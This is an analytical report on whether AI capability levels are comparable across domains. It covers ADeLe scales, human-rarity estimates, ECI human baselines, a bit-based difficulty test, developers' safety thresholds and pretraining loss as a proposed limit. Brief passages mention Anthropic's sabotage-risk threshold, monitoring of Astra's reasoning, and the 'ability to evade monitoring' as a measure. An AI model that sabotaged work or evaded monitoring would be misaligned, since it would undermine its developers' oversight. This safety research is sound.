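A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, estimated only from questions on which no other demand has a higher level. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions chosen in this way for natural science, and its ability was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest of these questions would have lowered its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. Unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a model's ability doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

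ADeLe's levels are a common scale only if level 3 means the same thing for every demand. For knowledge, Zhou and colleagues based the levels on stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study. Using statistics on how many people complete each stage, they estimated that about one person in 10^(L−1) could answer a question at level L, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. They then extended this rule of thumb to every other scale, without counting how many people can handle level 3 in, say, spatial reasoning.

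They also describe the levels as a ratio scale, with level 6 twice as demanding as level 3. They take this to mean that doubling the level halves the log-odds of success. But the logistic curve they fit doesn't have this property, and supports an interval scale at best. With an ability of 4.3 and a slope of 1, the log-odds are 2.3 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 4, which is much less than half.

### From test-takers to the world's population

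Romero and colleagues tried to replace the rule of thumb with data. They wanted to estimate the chance that a random person alive today would answer each question correctly, and they started from five sources of human results.

| Source | Who took it | Text-only questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | Pupils in grades 4 and 8 | 300 |
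| ICAR reasoning tests | Mostly young volunteers, many of them US students | 25 |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 middle-aged and older British adults | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

None of these groups represents the world's population, so the researchers asked five language models to estimate what percentage of people worldwide would answer each question correctly. Each model received the question, its correct answer, a description of the test-takers and their success rate. In one PISA question, for example, pupils had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his pace, and 19% succeeded. To estimate the worldwide percentage, the models had to take into account age, schooling, forgetting and health.

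Nobody can check these estimates directly, because nobody has given the questions to a sample of the world's population. The researchers therefore tested the method on a smaller problem. They gave the models one subgroup's results, such as those of the younger test-takers, and had them predict the result for everyone in the study. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR and 12 to 16 on TIMSS.

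These results can be compared with a baseline that assumes the whole sample does exactly as well as the subgroup. On ICAR, the baseline's error is 0.07, so the language models helped. On TIMSS, its error is 0.13, and two of the five models did slightly better while three did worse. The subgroup's unadjusted rates also correlated more strongly with the true rates (0.83) than any model's predictions did (0.71 at most).

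The TIMSS predictions also correlated with the true results much more strongly for some groups of countries than for others, which matters for a worldwide scale. The correlation was 0.59 for a group that includes the United States, England and Australia, and 0.02 for a group that includes Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

Even the good result on ICAR required much less extrapolation than going from a sample to all of humanity, because each subgroup was part of the sample that the models had to predict. When the models estimated world success rates for the UK Biobank questions, DeepSeek V3.1's estimates differed from the British results by 18 points on average and Grok 3's by 41, so the size of the adjustment depends heavily on which language model makes it.

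### How rare is level 3?

For each demand, Romero and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the rated level to the logarithm of the estimated success rate. The slope of the line gives a base B, which is how many times rarer success becomes with each additional level. If everyone succeeds at level 0, the share of people who succeed at level L is

p = B^(−L)

Knowledge has a base of 5.1, so p at level 3 is 1/5.1³, or about one person in 133. Volume has a base of 32, so p at the same level is 1/32³, or about one person in 33,000. Level 3 is therefore almost 250 times as rare for volume as for knowledge.

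That calculation uses only the slopes. The fitted lines also have different starting points, and including these changes the figures considerably.

| Demand | Base B | Success at level 3, from the base alone | Success at level 3, from the whole fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 2,800 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 310 |
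| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 133 | 1 in 270 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 13 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 56 |

The gap between volume and knowledge shrinks from nearly 250-fold to about tenfold, and spatial reasoning becomes rarer than comprehension. Either way, the same level was not equally rare on every scale, so by this standard an ADeLe profile with a 3 on two scales doesn't show equal capability. An evaluator could correct for this by converting each level to its estimated rarity. Romero and colleagues conclude that after such a correction, current AI models stand higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

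The exact figures are much less certain than the finding that the scales differ. All the questions are text-only, and most are easy or moderately hard, because they come largely from tests for schoolchildren and the general public. Success rates as low as one in 33,000 are almost impossible to observe. Even UK Biobank's 168,415 test-takers would include only about five people who could answer such a question, and on a multiple-choice test, people who guessed correctly would far outnumber them. Estimates of how rare high levels are therefore depend on language models' estimates and on extending a line beyond the best data.

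For social cognition, the line slopes the wrong way, meaning that questions rated as more demanding were easier for people. Romero and colleagues attribute this to having very few examples at levels 3 and 4. Another possible explanation is that the rubric doesn't track what people find hard, and the data aren't enough to tell which is right.

### Which people should count?

The world's population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, so matching a typical member of it is easier than matching an educated, healthy adult. Romero and colleagues reply that the population only sets the scale, much as an arbitrary standard set the length of the meter, and that any group can then be placed on it. That works within one domain. Across domains, a different population can change how levels compare, whereas a different unit of length never changes which of two tables is longer. If we counted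 only university graduates, success on the knowledge questions would become much more common, while success on the attention questions might hardly change.

A skill can also be rare because few people have had the opportunity or a reason to learn it, even if it isn't difficult. Only about one person in 20,000 speaks Icelandic, but nearly every child who grows up in Iceland learns it. Similarly, a problem that one person in 20,000 can solve might be hard for everyone who tries it, or it might use a programming language that few people have had reason to learn. Counting successes only among people who have studied the subject removes this effect, but then the comparison group changes from task to task, as it does in *Levels of AGI*.

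### Human groups on a scale built for AI

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the data behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the forerunner of the ECI. It treated each group as another AI model, using human scores that benchmark makers had published. On that paper's scale, average people scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, domain experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 2.54, which would put it level with the domain experts.

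The lab had to leave out 8 of the 38 benchmarks to get this sensible order. With all 38 included, average people ranked above both skilled generalists and experts. Missing data explains part of this. Researchers had mostly tested average people on common-sense questions and simple visual puzzles, which people find easy but AI models have found hard. They had tested skilled generalists mainly on difficult science questions. The analysis measures difficulty by what models fail at, so doing well on the puzzles raised average people's ranking a lot. When the lab filled some gaps with guessed scores, most expert groups moved back above average people, but average people still ranked higher than they should.

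More data wouldn't remove the underlying conflict. Suppose a puzzle benchmark and a science exam both have a slope of 1, and a model scores 50% on the puzzles and 88% on the exam. For the model, the puzzles are two units harder than the exam. An average person scores 88% on the puzzles and 27% on the exam, so for that person the exam is three units harder than the puzzles. No single pair of difficulties fits both the model and the person. Leaving out the puzzles produces a consistent scale, but only because the remaining benchmarks have roughly the same relative difficulty for people and models.

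The human scores are also a weak foundation for the scale:

- **Very small groups.** The "skilled generalist" score on a set of competition mathematics problems came from one computer science PhD student, who got 40%. The "top performer" was one three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who got 90%. Three volunteers provided the average-person score on a visual puzzle test.
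- **Different people under one label.** Skilled generalists were computer science students on a test of computer use, but PhD-level scientists from other fields on GPQA Diamond.
- **Different results for one label.** Two groups of domain experts scored 70% and 81% on GPQA Diamond. The second group's odds of success were almost twice the first's.

The lab cites Wei and colleagues, who concluded that existing human baselines are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support robust comparisons between people and AI. The lab also warns that reaching expert level on these benchmarks doesn't mean a model can replace an expert at work.

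### Measurement invariance between people and models

A test has measurement invariance between two groups if equally able members of both groups have the same chance of success on each question. If this condition fails on a particular question, that question has differential item functioning. With the puzzles and the science exam, the condition fails for whole benchmarks, because a person and a model who score equally well on one score very differently on the other.

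On some tasks, the problems that are harder for people are also harder for models. Romero and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a simple measure of difficulty predicted success for both on tasks such as additions and anagrams. But a comparison across domains also requires the hardest additions and the hardest anagrams to rank in the same order for people and models, and a match within each kind of task doesn't show that they do.

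Some statements about rarity hold without measurement invariance. If a model solves half of the biology questions that one person in 1,000 can solve, we can compare that result with its result on programming questions that equally few people can solve. But these results only cover the questions tested, so we can't conclude that the model has the other abilities of a person who can solve them. As the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab notes, someone who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about time or space, but a model might not. Evaluators therefore have to test each of a model's easier skills separately.

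### Four abilities instead of one

At the end of August 2026, the same lab replaced its single scale with four abilities. Every model and human group has a score for each ability, and each benchmark draws on the four in different proportions. The analysis can therefore represent a group of people who are strong on puzzles and weak on science exams. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single ability did.

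The lab named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models were ahead of every human group, including committees of experts. On agentic work, carrying out long tasks instead of answering questions, they were only reaching the level of skilled generalists. On fluid intelligence, measured mostly by abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average people but not experts. The fourth ability is measured by older question-answering tests that nobody had run on recent models, so those models' level on it is unknown.

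These results support a limited comparison across domains. If the best model scores above experts in science and below them on puzzles, it is more capable in science relative to experts, whatever zero and unit each scale has. But the two scales often use different people as experts, so this comparison is weaker than one that uses the same population for both.

The four abilities also depend on strong assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without further information, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The lab therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and assumed that new models in a family tend to improve on older ones. This means the lab assumed the sensible ranking of human groups rather than finding it in the data. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently,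 and in those runs the best models were still below average people on fluid intelligence.

Every model since 2023 scored above all the human groups on the science scale, but this may reflect recall more than research ability. Models can recall facts from every branch of science, while people specialize. Even specialists scored only 43% on one chemistry benchmark.

### Levels that no person reaches

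A scale based on how few people succeed can't rank tasks that no one can do. For a world population of about 8 billion, p = B^(−L) predicts fewer than one successful person beyond level 14 for knowledge and beyond level 6.6 for volume. Above those levels, the human success rate is zero for every task, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. *Levels of AGI* has the same limit, because Superhuman is its highest level. ADeLe's rubrics could in principle continue to level 8 or 20, but we couldn't use human success rates to check whether those levels were equal across domains.

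*Artificiality's First Exam*, from October 2026, proposes to measure difficulty from the question itself. Its questions are sequences to continue, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The rule behind this one is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. The difficulty of a question is

Kt = min [ c(p | x) + log₂ τ ]

Here x is the part of the sequence that the test-taker sees, and p is a description that lets a reference language model continue it correctly. The term c measures, in bits, how improbable the description is under the reference model given x, and τ is the number of tokens the model uses to produce the answer. "Min" means that we take the description with the lowest total that anyone has found. If the reference model gives a description a probability of 1 in 1,024, c is 10 bits. If the model then uses 256 tokens, that adds log₂ 256 = 8 bits,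 for a total of 18. Each additional bit doubles the work of a search that tries descriptions in order of their totals.

A weak model can use this method to write questions for a stronger one, because it starts with the rule and generates the sequence, while the test-taker has to infer the rule from the sequence. The method also rejects a question if a different rule of similar complexity fits the visible terms but continues the sequence differently. With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference, 51 of 151 generated questions passed every check.

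Twelve AI models took the test. The more bits a question had, the less often they solved it, with a rank correlation of −0.79 across all of them. Ten of the models also had an ECI score, which correlated at 0.76 with their ability as measured by this test. The group ranged from tiny models to leading ones, and such a wide range raises correlations like these. A simpler measure, how improbable the visible terms are, alone had a correlation of −0.68 with how often the models solved a question.

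The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, dropped below a one-third chance of success at about 190 bits, and the hardest question was at 380. The test could therefore measure much stronger models, although few questions lie in that range. The size of the range depends on the reference model. With a version of Microsoft's Phi-4 as the reference, it ran only from 178 to 187 bits.

Bits could in principle measure difficulty in both biology and programming, even for problems that no person can solve. But the current test covers only sequences in English, mostly about Western culture, and its difficulty scores depend on the reference model's training data. Suppose one reference model was trained on a lot of biology and assigns a certain biological rule 1,000 times the probability that another reference model does. A question that relies on this rule is then about 10 bits easier by the first model's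 measure, while a programming question might be equally difficult by both. Switching reference models would therefore change the gap between the two domains by about 10 bits, even if the questions and the model being tested stayed the same.

Scores from the three reference models in *Artificiality's First Exam* agree closely, but each score combines sequences from many subjects, so this agreement doesn't rule out such shifts. Calculating difficulty separately for each subject, with reference models trained on different material, would show how large the shifts are.

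## Do developers' safety thresholds mark equal levels of capability?

AI developers sort their models into levels of danger in fields as different as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI uses the same two labels, High and Critical, in every field it tracks, but its definitions don't support treating High in biology and High in cybersecurity as the same level of capability. Shared labels can still be a reasonable way to run a safety policy.

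### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). A capability is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI used this April 2025 version to assess its Astra model in August 2026, but announced that month that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

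Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out disastrous sabotage, but none for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and its September 2025 version defines the ones for weapons and cyberattacks by the harm a model could add.

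| Developer and level | Biological and chemical weapons | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Like giving every researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Helps an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or makes a biological threat "without human intervention" | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or plans and executes novel attacks given only a goal | "fully automated AI R&D" |
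| Anthropic, known weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training | No threshold | No threshold |
| Anthropic, highest | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind novel weapons | No threshold | Replaces all its research staff at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Helps with major attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Automates the work of any Google AI research team, or has substantially sped up AI progress |

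OpenAI's High thresholds measure different things in each domain. In biology, the threshold concerns what a person with little training can do with the model's help. In cybersecurity, it concerns what the model can do to a target largely by itself. In AI research, it concerns how much more a company's staff get done with its help.

The thresholds also use different baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and its help to researchers against their situation in 2024. Anthropic's baseline for its novel weapons threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Help that a 2022 chatbot could give therefore counts toward a threshold with a 2021 baseline but not one with a 2023 baseline.

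OpenAI's framework also gives biological and chemical capability a single rating. OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations, because biological threats can be more severe, and uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons as well. A High rating may therefore be based on little direct evidence about chemistry.

### Equal in what respect?

Two thresholds with one label could require similar capability, imply similar expected harm, or call for the same safeguards.

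The least plausible reading is that the two High thresholds mark similar capability. A model can reach High in biology by tutoring a novice well, explaining each step and spotting mistakes, while the novice does all the laboratory work. One way to reach High in cybersecurity is to automate an entire attack, with the model doing the work itself. A model could be excellent at one of these and poor at the other. Nobody has shown that the tasks behind the two thresholds take people equally long or that equally few people can do them.

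Expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity. OpenAI applies the same minimum for severe harm to every field it tracks: death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Harms above that minimum can still differ in severity, and comparing deaths with dollars requires an exchange rate that the framework doesn't give.

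Suppose a biological capability adds a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an attack that kills a million people, which is 100 expected deaths. A cyber capability adds a 1-in-10 chance of an attack that costs $200 billion, or $20 billion in expected damage. If we value preventing a death at $10 million, the expected cyber harm is 20 times as large. At $200 million per death, the two are equal. If software companies learn to fix flaws twice as fast, the expected cyber harm might also halve, even though the model's ability to find flaws stays the same.

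Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to defining levels by harm, since it uses nearly the same phrase for weapons and cyberattacks. But it sets only a minimum, and two models that both exceed it could differ a hundredfold in expected harm. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement works as an early warning and doesn't correspond to any particular amount of harm. OpenAI describes it as a milestone at which large investments in safety and security should already be well advanced, so that they are ready before a model becomes Critical.

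There is a stronger case that the thresholds mark equal safeguards, but only at the upper level, Critical. All three High thresholds require strong security controls. Biology and cybersecurity also require safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases the model, and cybersecurity adds safeguards against the model's own misbehavior when OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. The precautions required at High therefore differ by field. At Critical, the main requirement in all three fields is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Two Critical ratings therefore call for the same main response, whether or not the capabilities are equal.

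Anthropic has moved away from shared labels. Its earlier policies tied thresholds to AI Safety Levels such as ASL-3, each a package of protections. The current policy keeps the ASL-3 protections for known weapons, but it recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that a particular risk is low. Some requirements are still the same across fields. For both novel weapons and automated research, Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's level SL4, which is meant to stop very capable attackers. For automated research, it also recommends protection against a developer's own insiders, including its chief executive.

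### Cut scores and expert judgment

Testers have long attached labels such as "pass" to scores. The lowest score that earns a label is called a cut score, and one common way to set it is the Angoff method. A panel of experts imagines a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough to pass. Each expert estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of an expert's estimates is the score that expert expects the candidate to get, and the cut score is the average of these sums across the panel.

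| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Expected score | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

In this invented example the cut score is 3, so a candidate needs three correct answers out of five. If next year's questions are harder, the experts will give lower estimates and the cut score will fall, which keeps the standard roughly constant. But the standard comes from the experts' idea of "good enough". If every panelist agreed with Expert 2, the cut score would be 3.2 and candidates would need four correct answers.

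A nursing board and an aviation authority could both use this method. A pass would mean "good enough to practice" in each profession, but it would not mean that a new nurse and a new pilot are equally able. The shared label reflects two separate decisions, each of which can be well founded. Similarly, OpenAI can defend High in biology and High in cybersecurity as points where its existing precautions are no longer enough, without having measured the two capabilities on one scale.

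The Angoff method would be harder to use for AI. Nursing examiners have worked with many barely competent nurses, but biologists may never have seen a model that is only just able to help a novice make a weapon. They also can't assume, as they usually could with a person, that a model that answers the hard questions will answer the easy ones. Anthropic accepts that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed the company's thresholds. Its policy therefore describes a standard but leaves open both the test and the cut score.

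The right cut score also depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If a false alarm costs F and missing a dangerous model costs M, a developer that wants to minimize expected cost should add safeguards once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds

F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability that the model has the capability reaches 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the developer should act at 1%. A company that fears a pandemic more than a wave of cyberattacks should therefore act on weaker evidence in biology. Two models could then receive the same safeguards, and perhaps the same label, even though one is much more likely than the other to have the capability in question.

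### The evidence behind a rating

OpenAI applied two standards of proof to Astra within a month. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's written reasoning wherever it acted as an agent. On September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

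Saying that a model "meets" a capability threshold is different from saying that evaluators "cannot rule out" that it does. Evaluators could be unable to rule it out because the model is just below the threshold or because they have barely tested it. Adding safeguards on that basis makes sense when missing a dangerous capability would be very harmful. But only a finding that the model meets the threshold is of much use for comparing capability, so a comparison of ratings across fields has to use the same standard of proof in each.

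Cybersecurity tests can come fairly close to what the threshold describes. Evaluators can build a copy of a well-protected system, let the model attack it, and check whether the attack works, though it is uncertain how far a few such successes extend to "many" real systems. In biology, evaluators cannot ethically ask novices to make a weapon and count how many succeed. They have to combine knowledge tests, harmless laboratory tasks and expert opinion to estimate how much better a novice would do with the model than with the tools of 2021. The biology rating therefore depends on more steps of inference than the cybersecurity rating, even if both are correct.

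Assessments of AI research capability use another kind of evidence. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the model's sabotage risk. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked at whether its models' overall capability was rising faster than before. That evidence concerns a company's whole series of models, while Astra's cyber rating concerns what one model can do.

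OpenAI has also begun to use a model as a threshold. Constantin reports that the company now requires its new monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to computing costs, for all reinforcement learning on models "at Sol capability and above", referring to GPT-5.6 Sol. Applying this rule requires only ranking models by general capability, not scoring them in biology or hacking. But it could miss a model that is weaker than Sol overall and stronger at one dangerous task.

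### Do the levels match across developers?

The closest match is for known biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's lower one both concern help for people with a basic technical background. OpenAI's mentions only creating a weapon, while Anthropic's also covers obtaining and deploying one. Anthropic also requires that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that crossed one of these thresholds would probably cross the other, but a model could cross only OpenAI's.

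The upper thresholds differ more. Anthropic's depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds. It concerns weapons that could cause events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. OpenAI's Critical threshold also includes a model that can complete the production of an already regulated biological agent without human help. A model that could do this but had no special skill in designing novel weapons would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold but not Anthropic's upper threshold.

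The levels can't match in cybersecurity because Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold. If Anthropic had built Astra, the model's cyber capability alone would not have crossed any threshold in the policy. It might have mattered for the sabotage threshold, since a model that can break into protected systems has more ways to cause harm from inside a company.

For AI research, both companies measure the speed of progress, but they require different speedups. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical is whether a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. Anthropic's test is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably because of automated research. If both used the same baseline, a tripled pace would meet Anthropic's test but not OpenAI's. However, OpenAI compares the pace with 2024, while Anthropic compares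 it with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI, and also with the pace it would otherwise expect.

The meaning of "double" also depends on the scale. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Twice the progress is then two normal years' worth in one year, or an 81-fold improvement. This is double on a logarithmic scale, but nine times the normal improvement on an ordinary scale. A logarithmic scale is a natural choice for computing power. The units for capability are less settled, and whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on them.

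### Pretraining loss as a single limit

A rule that applied one number to every company would avoid the need to compare these definitions. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes basing such a rule on pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Under his proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone.

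Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possibility. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Averaged over N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A lower loss means better prediction. Researchers measure loss on text the model has not seen in training.

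According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

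Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict or, equivalently, compress a huge amount of data. If that is right, loss tracks the common source of capability in every field, and a limit on loss would restrain capability in all of them at once. Measuring loss also requires no human graders, and a model can't reach the top of the scale as quickly as it can on a benchmark.

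OpenAI's data suggest that progress in pretraining has sped up sharply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that METR fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Loss would take roughly three years to fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, and about five or six months at the later one.

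The early rate is an average over an uneven decline. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line falls over the whole period before the bend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose quickly for much of that time, and Epoch AI dates its acceleration to April 2024. Measured by loss, AI progress would appear to speed up nearly two years after that.

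Some of the later fall in loss could come from the choice of test. OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code, and developers have been training recent models more heavily on code. The set of held-out code is also small, as OpenAI admits. Mowshowitz relays the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artifact, but doubts it himself. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this.

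### The difficulties Pachocki concedes

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki himself raises. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they are not tied to evaluations that people can act on, they leave out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

The separation between loss and evaluations matters most for safety thresholds. We can't tell from a loss of 0.76 whether a model can help a novice make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. OpenAI noticed the mathematics results at that level and matched them to the loss afterward. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Developers who set a limit at 0.70 would therefore be deciding how much unknown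 capability to accept, without tying the limit to a particular danger in any field.

Steps along the scale are hard to compare because the minimum possible loss is unknown. Text is never completely predictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70. That drop of 0.06 is 38% of the way to the best possible model if the minimum is 0.60, but only 13% if the minimum is 0.30.

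### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees several drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code or solving science problems.

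oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese account of the reply, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The index in the last column is Anthropic's own capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. A minimum allowed loss of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

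These figures show that loss can't rank finished models, even within one company and on one test set. They are still consistent with Pachocki's view that pretraining supplies the intelligence that later training harnesses. Reinforcement learning may have produced o3 only because its pretrained model was already good.

The companies' losses aren't comparable with each other either, because each company measures on its own code. According to oaoage, Kaplan holds that only the slopes can be compared, but slopes also depend on the unit of text used to measure loss. Suppose two companies have equally good models with a loss of 0.25 per character. The first company's tokens average three characters and the second's average four, so their losses per token are 0.75 and 1.00. If both improve by a tenth, the losses fall by 0.075 and 0.10, so the second company seems to be improving a third faster.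 Converting every loss to the same unit of text would remove this difference, but not one caused by the code itself, such as when one company's codebase is repetitive and has little unpredictability left.

Kaplan also warns that if a limit kept companies from advancing pretraining, they would scale up reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous path (The Rupture Brief, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). He prefers to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would cover more of what matters, but it again requires deciding when levels on different scales are equally worrying.

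### Anthropic's capability index

The index in Kaplan's figures is a variant of the ECI that is sometimes called the AECI. Anthropic applied Epoch AI's software to about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and to hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Like the ECI, the AECI uses item response theory to give each model a single score. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced the AECI in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

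A score of 149 on this scale isn't equivalent to 149 on Epoch's, even though the numbers look similar and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 on both. The scores depend on which benchmarks go into the analysis.

Few models have been tested on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so little data links the two sets. Suppose only five models have results on both, and all five do unusually well on the internal ones. The analysis will then underestimate how hard the internal benchmarks are and give too low a score to any model tested mainly on them. This could distort comparisons between Claude models, for which Anthropic has many internal results, and other companies' models. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is probably more reliable, since most of the evidence on both is likely to come from the same public benchmarks.

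Anthropic uses the index to look for the acceleration described in its research threshold. It fitted a straight line to eight of its leading models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, or about five months ahead, while Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above it. One model that far above the line can't establish a sustained doubling, which would mean about 27 points a year. The calculation also assumes that index points are equal steps of capability.

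OpenAI's own unit of progress, the generational improvement, is no more consistent. Its framework gives the change from o1 to o3 as an example, which is 6.5 points on Anthropic's index, while the change from GPT-4o to o1 is 15.5 points. If both count as one generation, producing "a generation" in a fifth of the time could mean very different rates of progress.

### How much would a limit on loss slow AI down?

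Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how quickly models improve when their loss doesn't. He used 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one. He then fitted the equation

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain in ECI among models with equal loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so models with a fixed loss improved about 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss would slow progress by about half at most.

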